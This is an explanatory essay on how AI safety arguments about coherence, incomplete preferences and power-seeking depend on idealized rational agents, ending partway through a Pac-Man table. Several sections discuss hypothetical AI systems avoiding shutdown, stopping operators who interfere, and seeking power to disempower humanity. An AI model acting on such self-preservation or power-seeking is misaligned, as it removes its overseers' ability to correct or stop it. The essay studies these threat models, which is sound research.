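# Which AI safety arguments assume idealized rational agents?

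## What is an idealized rational agent, and how do real agents differ?

An idealized rational agent has consistent preferences and beliefs and always picks the option with the highest expected utility, using no time or computation to do so. Economists and philosophers developed the idea as a model of choice under uncertainty. AI safety researchers apply it to an AI system pursuing a goal, a person deciding whether to switch that system off, a company deciding how fast to build the next one, and a government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project.

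The rational-agent model supports both alarming and comforting conclusions. If a capable AI maximizes the expected value of almost any goal, it has a reason to resist shutdown, because it would achieve little of that goal once switched off. If governments weigh the consequences correctly, a credible threat of sabotage should keep them from racing for dominance. Real machines, people and governments don't fully match the model, which weakens some of these conclusions more than others.

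### The single agent

An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker values staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the ideal walker takes it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. A walker who values the same three outcomes at 4, 2 and 8 ranks them identically but should leave the umbrella at home, because leaving it has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4.

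Such sums make sense only if the agent's preferences have a certain structure. They must be complete, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They must also be transitive: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. (With two further conditions on gambles, these make up the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.)

The ideal agent also updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The rule multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose the first walker hears a forecast of dry weather, and the forecaster issues that forecast before 80% of dry days and 30% of wet ones. The probability of rain falls from 0.6 to 0.18/0.50, or 0.36. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 6.4, so the walker changes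 plan.

Idealized rationality does not determine what an agent should want. *Expected utility agent*, a reference article by Yudkowsky and alexei for the AI safety community, allows for "selfishness, altruism, or paperclips". Paperclips are the field's stock example of a goal that is worthless to humans.

The most unrealistic part of the ideal is that thinking takes no time or effort. An agent that fully met it would know everything that follows logically from its beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage described this problem in the 1960s, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes. He wrote that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

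### The agent in a game

When the outcome depends on what others do, theorists usually also assume that each player knows the payoffs and that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Common knowledge here means that each is rational, each knows that the others are, each knows that the others know it, and so on without end. *Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2014) compares common knowledge of rationality to the frictionless surfaces of mechanics, and adds that attempts to formalize it are prone to paradox, for instance when the players' rationality includes a principle of caution.

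The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two arrested accomplices can each stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). In the version below, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting either way, and so does Column. Both defect and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

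The argument for this result hardly uses the common knowledge assumptions that textbooks present with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so neither has to form a view of how the other thinks.

Changing one payoff means that we need a premise about Row's rationality to work out Column's best choice, which we did not need in the original game. Suppose Column's payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 5 to 2. Column now does better to cooperate if Row cooperates, earning 3 instead of 2, but still does better to defect if Row defects. If Column knows that Row is rational, Column expects Row to defect and so defects too. But if Column thinks Row is unreliable and will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns Column 3*p* on average and defecting earns 1 + *p*, so Column should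 cooperate if *p* is greater than one half.

Equilibrium reasoning generally requires less shared rationality than is often assumed, but more accurate beliefs. Brandenburger and Aumann's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) proved that for two players, it is enough if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. They don't need endless layers of knowledge about each other's rationality. Such knowledge isn't sufficient either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), two rational players who both want to make matching choices will still fail to match if each guesses wrongly. Rival governments would likewise need correct expectations of one another, even if each had proof that the others were rational.

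### Why theorists use the ideal

Theorists assume idealized agents partly for convenience. A utility function and a probability function determine what a maximizer will do, so a theorist can prove things about it without describing how it thinks. The economist Milton Friedman defended the practice by saying that economists can model people *as if* they maximized, whatever goes on in their heads. The assumption also makes some predictions possible. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who has watched a competent, optimizing AI in one setting can sometimes rule out certain actions in another.

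Expected utility theory is also an account of how one ought to choose, and evidence that people choose otherwise does not refute it as a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on competing theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, though it is challenged by cases of infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

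Neither consideration would give much reason to expect future machines to fit the ideal. A stronger reason would be that agents approach the ideal as they become more capable. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that researchers who try to align AI with human values have traditionally accepted that humans break the rules of expected utility, but assumed that sufficiently advanced AI will follow them. They reject this assumption, arguing that a rational agent need not follow those rules. If capable systems do converge on the ideal, the inconsistencies of present systems are temporary and a poor guide to how future systems will behave. The model's convenience is not evidence for or against such convergence.

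### Bounded agents

The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. A bounded agent pursues its goals with limited information, time and computation, and so settles for approximations. Simon's best-known example is satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option it finds that meets it. A house seller whose aspiration level is 300,000 might receive offers of 280,000, 310,000 and 340,000, in that order. The seller would accept the second offer, whereas an agent with perfect foresight would wait for the third.

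Simon's argument for taking such procedures seriously began with chess, where calculating the best move exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Many economists accepted the point but still modeled the agent as a maximizer, now one that also takes into account the time and effort of thinking. Simon instead wanted an account of how the agent searches and when it stops.

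Current AI systems are bounded in this sense. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies Simon's description to AI agents that plan and act over long periods. These agents cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures, and they must also decide how much computation, money and human attention to use on each decision. Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard in general, which means, roughly, that no known method does it quickly in every case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) accepts that this limit applies to both humans and machines, but argues that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty.

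Bounded does not mean weak. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without solving chess.

### Noise, and shifts of goal

Other models keep the agent's goal fixed and make its choices unreliable. The usual one is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. The probability of choosing option *i* is

P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ)

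where uᵢ is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. Take two options with utilities 1 and 0. At β = 0 the agent picks the better one 50% of the time, which is a coin toss. At β = 1 it does so 73% of the time and at β = 5, 99.3%. As β grows without limit, the idealized maximizer returns.

The formula follows from R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, and engineers use it to predict how people move around robots, as in *LESS is More* (2020). β has several interpretations. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) treats it as the resources available for deliberation, which would make noise in people's choices a result of limited resources. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) is more skeptical, saying that the arguments for the rule "look a bit weak" and that its main merit seems to be that the mathematics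 is easy.

Under the softmax rule, the odds of choosing the better option depend only on β multiplied by the gap in utility, so an agent with β = 1 that faces a gap of 5 also chooses the better option 99.3% of the time. Softmax agents therefore make small mistakes often and disastrous ones rarely. That would be reassuring in a person who controls an off-switch, but nothing guarantees that people err this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human error is systematic. People respond to how a question is framed, feel losses more than gains, and misjudge very small and very large probabilities. These mistakes lean in one direction, so repeating the choice does not average them away.

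An erratic agent's choices vary from one occasion to the next in ways that serve no stable goal. Suppose a system randomly adopts one of two opposite goals each morning and pursues it with β = 5. Over a year it picks each option about half the time, so an observer who pooled the record would conclude that it chooses at random, with β = 0. On any given day, though, it chooses the option that serves its current goal 99.3% of the time. Steady noise makes an agent less effective at pursuing a fixed goal, but an agent whose goals shift may be fully effective for as long as each goal lasts, which could be long enough to do damage. Such shifts need not make the agent inconsistent at any one moment, just as people can change their minds without being irrational.

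### The ideologically driven agent

An ideologically driven agent refuses to trade off some values, or shields some beliefs from evidence, whether or not it otherwise reasons well. Its preferences can be fully consistent, because expected utility theory does not require them to be selfish or moderate. An agent that gives one cause a million times the weight of everything else can satisfy every axiom. If no amount of anything else could compensate for the cause, a single real-valued utility function can no longer represent the agent's preferences, but they can still form a complete and transitive ranking. An agent can also shield a belief from evidence while following Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor, so a possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Calling such an agent irrational therefore often misdescribes the problem,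 which lies in its values or its initial beliefs.

### States and companies as single minds

Arguments about deterrence and competition usually make one more idealization, the unitary-actor assumption, which treats a state or a company as one mind with one set of preferences. But a group of rational members may not act rationally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two rational players reach a result that both dislike. Voting can even leave a group without a consistent ranking of its options. Suppose three factions in a cabinet must choose whether to race, negotiate or wait. The first ranks the options in that order, the second prefers negotiating, then waiting, then racing, and the third prefers waiting, then racing, then negotiating. Two of the three factions favour racing over negotiating, two favour negotiating over waiting, and two favour waiting over racing. Each faction's preferences are consistent,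 but the cabinet's majority preferences form a cycle, so a rival trying to infer "what the government wants" from its decisions would be looking for a single ranking that does not exist.

### How to test an argument

Any argument that relies on idealized agents has to face the same three questions:

1. Where does the argument use rationality? The premise may concern an agent's own choices, its beliefs about others, or the unity of a group.
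2. When that premise is relaxed, does the conclusion survive, weaken, vanish or reverse?
3. Does the relaxed agent make the world safer, or only less predictable?

The prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs uses rationality only to assume that each player picks the better of two options. Suppose both players are instead softmax agents at β = 1, and each expects the other to defect. Defecting then pays 1 and cooperating pays 0, so each player defects 73% of the time and cooperates by mistake the other 27%. Mutual defection occurs in about 53% of games instead of all of them, and the average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.73, so the mistakes help both sides. The same error rate would be disastrous in a game where restraint is the best choice and a mistake means an attack.

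An AI can also become less predictable without becoming safer. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that maximizes only approximately. An observer can rule out an action by an ideal maximizer if some alternative looks better to it under every set of beliefs about the world that fits its past behaviour. For an approximate maximizer, the alternative has to be better by some margin, because the AI may not notice or act on smaller differences. The observer can therefore rule out fewer actions, including dangerous ones, and may lose a guarantee about how the AI will behave.

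## Do coherence theorems show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility?

The main reason to expect capable machines to approach the ideal is the coherence argument, which starts from the fact that inconsistent choices can be costly. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky made it a familiar part of the case that advanced AI could be dangerous. It has three steps:

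1. If an agent does not maximize expected utility, some series of choices will leave it worse off, by its own lights, than it needed to be.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such needless losses.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

As in Friedman's defence of the model, "as if" concerns the AI's choices and not how it arrives at them.

In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a slice of mushroom, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps that for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. They now have the slice they started with and one penny less. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. The person's strategy is dominated, because refusing every trade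 would have done at least as well in every respect they care about and better in at least one.

No utility function can represent these circular preferences, because the three numbers would have to satisfy x > y > z > x. Many non-circular preferences also can't be represented by a utility function, and step 1 has to cover them all.

### What the theorems prove

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

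| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both) |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over along a chain. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | If M ranks between L and N, the agent will give up M for a good enough chance of L, but not for a poor enough one. | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |
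| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change the preference. | If L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for every p strictly between 0 and 1 |

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

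where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to outcome ω. The converse holds too, so an agent that breaks even one axiom is not an expected utility maximizer. But the theorem mentions no trades and no losses. It describes the agents that satisfy the axioms and leaves open whether an AI will be one of them.

Dutch book arguments do concern losses. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and also gives no rain a probability of 0.6. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It has then spent $1.20 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1. In general, an agent is open to a guaranteed loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. By a related argument, the same is true of an agent that plans to update by a rule other than Bayes'. These arguments assume that the agent will bet at the odds its beliefs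 suggest. They also constrain only its beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities could still have circular preferences about pizza.

The complete class theorem comes closer to supporting step 1. It concerns policies, which specify an action for every observation the agent might make. In the theorem's simplest form, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible states of the world. The theorem derives the agent's probabilities but assumes that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences.

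The general claim that only expected utility maximizers avoid dominated strategies also fails in some games. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a counterexample with a hidden whole number. The player can refuse to play, which gives a middling outcome, or name a number, which gives the worst outcome if it matches the hidden one and the best outcome otherwise. No strategy dominates refusing, because any number the player names might match. But an expected utility maximizer would never refuse. Infinitely many numbers have to share a total probability of 1, so some are extremely unlikely. Even a player who thinks losing is a million times as bad as winning is good should name a number, because some numbers have less than a one-in-two-million chance of matching. One commenter suspected that such cases disappear in richer environments, where a player this cautious would miss many good bets,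 but nobody in the discussion proved it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers had cited and argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them establishes step 1. A commenter objected that the theorems are real and describe a kind of coherence, and that it is reasonable to expect a powerful and useful system to have complete preferences. The objection to the title is fair, but the theorems don't show whether to expect completeness. That takes a money-pump argument, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson had published a book of these in 2022, with one for each axiom. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on his argument for completeness.

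### The money pump against incomplete preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences has a preferential gap between some pair of options. It prefers neither, and a small improvement to one of them doesn't change that. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone exactly indifferent between the two would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it, but many people would still have no preference. They may have to pick one anyway, and they can do so arbitrarily, but that doesn't show that they value the two equally.

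Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of the other two. The pump has two decision points, or nodes:

- **Node 1.** The agent has A and may swap it for B. It prefers neither, so it might swap.
- **Node 2.** The agent has B and may swap it for A−. Again it prefers neither, so it might swap.

An agent that swaps both times ends up with only the egg, when it could have kept the egg and the dollar. It followed a dominated strategy even though it knew about both trades from the start.

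This pump is weaker than the one with the pizzas. The pizza eater keeps trading around the circle because they strictly prefer each new slice to the last. Here the agent could stop at either node without acting against any preference. Thornley's policy for stopping is to never choose an option worse than one already turned down. The agent may give up A for B at node 1, but at node 2 it remembers that it turned down A, which is better than A−, and keeps B. The policy settles a choice that the agent's preferences left open, so the agent avoids the loss without completing its preferences.

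### How much foresight does the escape need?

Thornley's general defence of this policy also makes idealizing assumptions. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can reason by backward induction, working out what it would choose at the last choice, using that to decide the choice before, and so on back to the start. Such an agent never faces a situation where every option is worse than something it gave up, because it foresees the situation and avoids it.

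A bounded agent may not foresee that a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it turned down will leave it with no permitted choice. Suppose Simon's house seller turns down 310,000 in the hope of more, and then receives offers of only 300,000 and 290,000. Both are worse than the rejected offer, and so is keeping the house. Taken literally, the policy now forbids all three, and a seller who responded by refusing all further offers would do worst of all. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes a similar point about someone who rejects their first suitor and then, to follow the policy, rejects everyone after.

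How much foresight the agent needs depends on the game. It needs none in the A, B, A− pump, or in any other game where it can always keep what it has, as long as it remembers what it has turned down. Suppose it holds B, has turned down A, and refuses a new offer because the offer is worse than A. The agent can't prefer that offer to B, because then B would be worse than A, and the agent would never have given up A to get B. In most real situations, though, the agent can't always keep what it has, because offers expire and circumstances change.

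That doesn't show that complete preferences are better. A house seller with complete preferences and no foresight would regret refusing 310,000 just as much, and Thornley attributes such losses to missing knowledge. An agent with complete preferences can keep fewer records, since its best remaining option doesn't depend on what it has turned down, but it must first be able to compare every pair of options it could ever meet. Whether complete or incomplete preferences take fewer resources for a bounded agent will vary with the task, and no theorem determines the answer.

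### Would an AI close its own gaps?

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a system with preferential gaps would do better by removing them in advance. They model the system as a committee of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

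They could agree beforehand to drop those two vetoes. Suppose that over many evenings the agreement turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. The pair ends up with ten more pepperoni pizzas, ten fewer mushroom and the same number of anchovy, which both of them prefer. (If the two kinds of change wouldn't balance, the pair can drop each veto with a probability chosen so that they do.) The committee now ranks pepperoni over anchovy and anchovy over mushroom, so its preferences no longer have gaps.

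The argument matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build an AI that is willing to shut down when someone presses a button. If capable agents tend to lose these gaps, the AI might stop being willing to shut down.

Wentworth and Lorell note that the committee members in their model oddly look ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. They expect the argument to hold for members who always look ahead, but they don't prove it. The current model best fits cases where the planning happens outside the system, for instance when a designer or a training process shapes a short-sighted system's preferences. An agent that could foresee the trades could use Thornley's policy and would have less need for new preferences.

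Petersen (2023) answers with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen first shows that when outcomes are certain, even an agent with no foresight cannot be forced into a sure loss, provided that no cycle in its preferences contains a strict preference. Such an agent might still stumble into a loss, as in the A, B, A− pump, and avoiding that takes planning. Petersen proposes a rule under which the agent considers the plans that are currently acceptable, discards any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point, and chooses freely among the rest. An agent that plans with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and Petersen extends the result to cases of uncertainty.

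An agent following such a rule might still, after enough choices, act just like one with complete preferences. Petersen proves a limit on this for an agent that keeps discovering decisions it had not imagined, in settings without chance events. If the outcomes fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes, then at least one outcome from each class stays open to arbitrary choice, however many choices the agent meets. For example, an agent that can't compare eggs with albums may learn to insist on the best egg and the best album, but it will never have to rank one above the other.

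One reader objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. For example, an AI might have a gap between a future in which someone presses its shutdown button and one in which nobody does. It might pick one arbitrarily and then work to bring it about, stopping its operators if they got in the way. Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. This seems right about the mule's preferences, but it is less reassuring about the AI, because its operators care what it does after it chooses. The theorems undermine step 1, because they describe agents that avoid needless losses without maximizing expected utility. They don't show whether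 gaps would make an AI safe to switch off.

### Does maximizing expected utility rule anything out?

Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even if step 3 were true, it would tell us very little, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot does exactly what it in fact does at each moment, and 0 to every other history. The pizza eater can likewise avoid the charge of incoherence by valuing the trip around the circle.

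*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped the traveller, because the traveller wanted to visit Paris. We can call a series of trades a money pump only if we already know that the agent cares about what it ends up with and not about how it got there, and the axioms don't establish that.

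*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Some defenders of the theorems say that if an AI cares about future outcomes and pursues them competently, expected utility is the right way to model it. On this view, the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should choose, but evidence that an AI will be goal-directed must come from elsewhere. Training could provide some, because developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores them on results, and an agent that wastes its time going in circles will score badly. But Levine warns that an agent trained to maximize a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially once conditions differ from those in training.

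Grace replies to Shah that risk depends on which behaviour is likely, while Shah's argument only concerns which behaviour is possible. She also argues that coherence depends on an agent's internal workings as well as its actions. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first got for $5. An outside observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the assistant actually wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change. Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent less wasteful, and therefore more effective at pursuing goals.

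One could also restore some content to the theory by considering the length of the utility function. The function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch, so it predicts nothing beyond what the observer has already recorded. A short function such as "profit" can predict what a trader will do in new markets. One would have to study a given AI to find out whether a short function fits its behavior.

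Coherence theorems allow preferences about almost anything, which makes them uninformative but also gives designers more options. By 2026 some critics of the coherence argument were using this freedom to describe agents that are fully coherent and not especially dangerous. For example, a designer could start with a trader that maximizes profit and define a second agent's utility by what the first would do. When the first would make a legal trade, the second gets 1 for making the same trade. When the first would break the law, the second gets 1 for making no trade. Anything else gets 0. The second agent maximizes expected utility and can't be money-pumped, yet it will give up any profit that requires a crime, because its preferences are about its own actions. Preferences can also cover a limited domain. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any human and never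 tries to tamper with its opponent's computer.

These examples show that an agent can be both coherent and restrained, but not that developers will build such agents. Results are usually easier to score than conduct. A trader's profit, for example, is visible the same day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Imitating a profit-maximizer also requires having one first, which could itself be dangerous if the system is very capable. But companies have commercial reasons to want restrained agents, since an unrestrained one could lose their money or data. It is hard to say whether such restraint would survive once AI systems were designing their successors.

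### Who exploits the AI, and what does consistency cost?

The philosopher Adam Bales found in 2023 that the exploitation argument fails in several places, though weaker versions of each premise hold up. For example, no known money pump exploits agents that violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, a penny to avoid a 1% chance, a penny to avoid a 0.1% chance, and so on without limit. The agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look unwise.

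Bales also objects to step 2 on the grounds that a money pump requires someone who knows the AI's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right goods to trade. If no such person exists, the AI loses nothing by having exploitable preferences. If one does, that person can also use fraud, threats or better information, which work on agents with consistent preferences too.

An agent can also lose by being inconsistent when nobody is exploiting it. Arbital's article describes a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100. An administrator who funds the transplant and then can't afford the training saves fewer lives than the same budget could have saved. To save as many lives as possible, the administrator must act roughly as if each life had a single price in dollars. This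 version of the argument is more convincing than the ones with money pumps, because agents always have limited budgets but don't always face clever adversaries. However, it assumes that the agent wants as much as possible of something.

Yudkowsky concedes in the Arbital article that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. An agent facing just 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row has more than a billion possible plans. He adds that people may be unable to spot the mistakes a powerful AI still makes, so it could look coherent to us. Bales replies, in effect, that the effort needed for consistency could go to something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. We might therefore expect an AI to be fairly consistent in situations it often faces, or where mistakes would harm it most, and less consistent elsewhere.

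Even an AI that could redesign itself might not want to remove every inconsistency in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it has to reverse one of these preferences, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though the original AI prefers C.

Whether coherence emerges anyway depends on selection. Grace lists three routes: an agent may reform itself, its makers may build or select more consistent agents, and consistent agents may outcompete the rest. She doesn't claim to know how strong these forces are. They have not made humans coherent, since people still violate the independence axiom in well-known experiments. A company can also stay in business even if its board, voting by majority, has circular preferences. These precedents are only a rough guide to AI, because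 developers can select much faster than evolution or markets do. Researchers can also measure the consistency of language models directly.

Training may also impose completeness through the way developers collect preference data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that raters generally have to choose one of two answers and have no way to say that they can't compare them. A system trained on this data can learn to rank options that the raters couldn't compare. The raters' arbitrary choices will also look like errors, so a perfectly rational rater can appear noisy. If an AI's complete preferences come from this kind of data, developers could change them by changing the questions they ask raters.

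An agent can lose to a money pump and still be dangerous. Suppose an erratic system picks one of two goals at random each morning and pays a penny to swap its holdings whenever the goal has changed. The goal changes about every other day, so the system loses about $1.82 a year, which would hardly limit what it can do.

A coherent ideologue passes every test in the coherence argument. An agent that gives its cause an enormous but finite weight can't be money-pumped. One that refuses to trade the cause for anything violates only continuity, the axiom for which there is no money pump. The ideologue's beliefs can be just as extreme, because a Dutch book works only against probabilities that are inconsistent with each other, and absurd probabilities can be consistent. The complete class theorem also requires a positive probability for every possible state of the world, but one in a trillion is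 enough. Pressure toward coherence would make this agent pursue its cause with less waste, without changing the cause.

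## Does the prediction that AI will seek power depend on perfect rationality?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. An AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips would both achieve more if they stayed switched on and controlled more money and computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012, arguing that survival, stable goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Later writers often group these means under the term "power".

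### Three claims in one thesis

The case for catastrophe needs more than this, according to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

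The claim that power is useful asks little of the agent's rationality. It assumes only that the agent would use its power competently, since a compulsive gambler can end up worse off after inheriting a fortune. (Even this claim has critics. Sharadin (2024) considers two accounts of what it means to promote a goal, and argues that accepting either one weakens the support for the alarming conclusions.)

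The claim that agents will pursue power assumes that they notice that power is useful and weigh this against what they would give up to get it. Better reasoning can therefore lead an agent not to seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a fortune would help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to seek one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it were perfectly rational, it would go straight to the shop, because stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

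The claim about catastrophe depends mostly on what else the agent values. Thorstad could use more money but cares too much about other people, fairness and the rule of law to rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, and perfect reasoning would not change that decision. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that nothing the AI values would outweigh what it gains by disempowering humanity.

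### The theorem for optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states the second claim mathematically. It models the world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

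They define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could collect from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over reward functions, and the fraction converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, it has 9/10.

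The theorem doesn't assume that rewards are random. It applies to any reward function and compares two actions across every way of shuffling that function's rewards among the states. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the other action offers, plus other options, at least as many shufflings favour the larger region as the smaller one. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so most shufflings make avoiding it optimal for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward.

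Power in this sense can be harmless. Turner and colleagues expect an optimal robot in a room with a vase to avoid smashing the vase straight away, because it couldn't undo the damage and would have fewer options afterwards. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds that shutdown avoidance mainly helps to explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, not why the AI would try.

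The theorem assumes a highly idealized agent that sees the whole state of the world and always finds the optimal policy.

### Removing optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result does not require agents to be optimal. Its simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can reach either an apple or a cherry. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes (death, apple and cherry) in six ways, giving six possible utility functions. The table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives under four decision rules. The softmax chooser has β = 1, and the satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

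| Utility of death, apple, cherry | Maximizer | Softmax chooser | Satisficer | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
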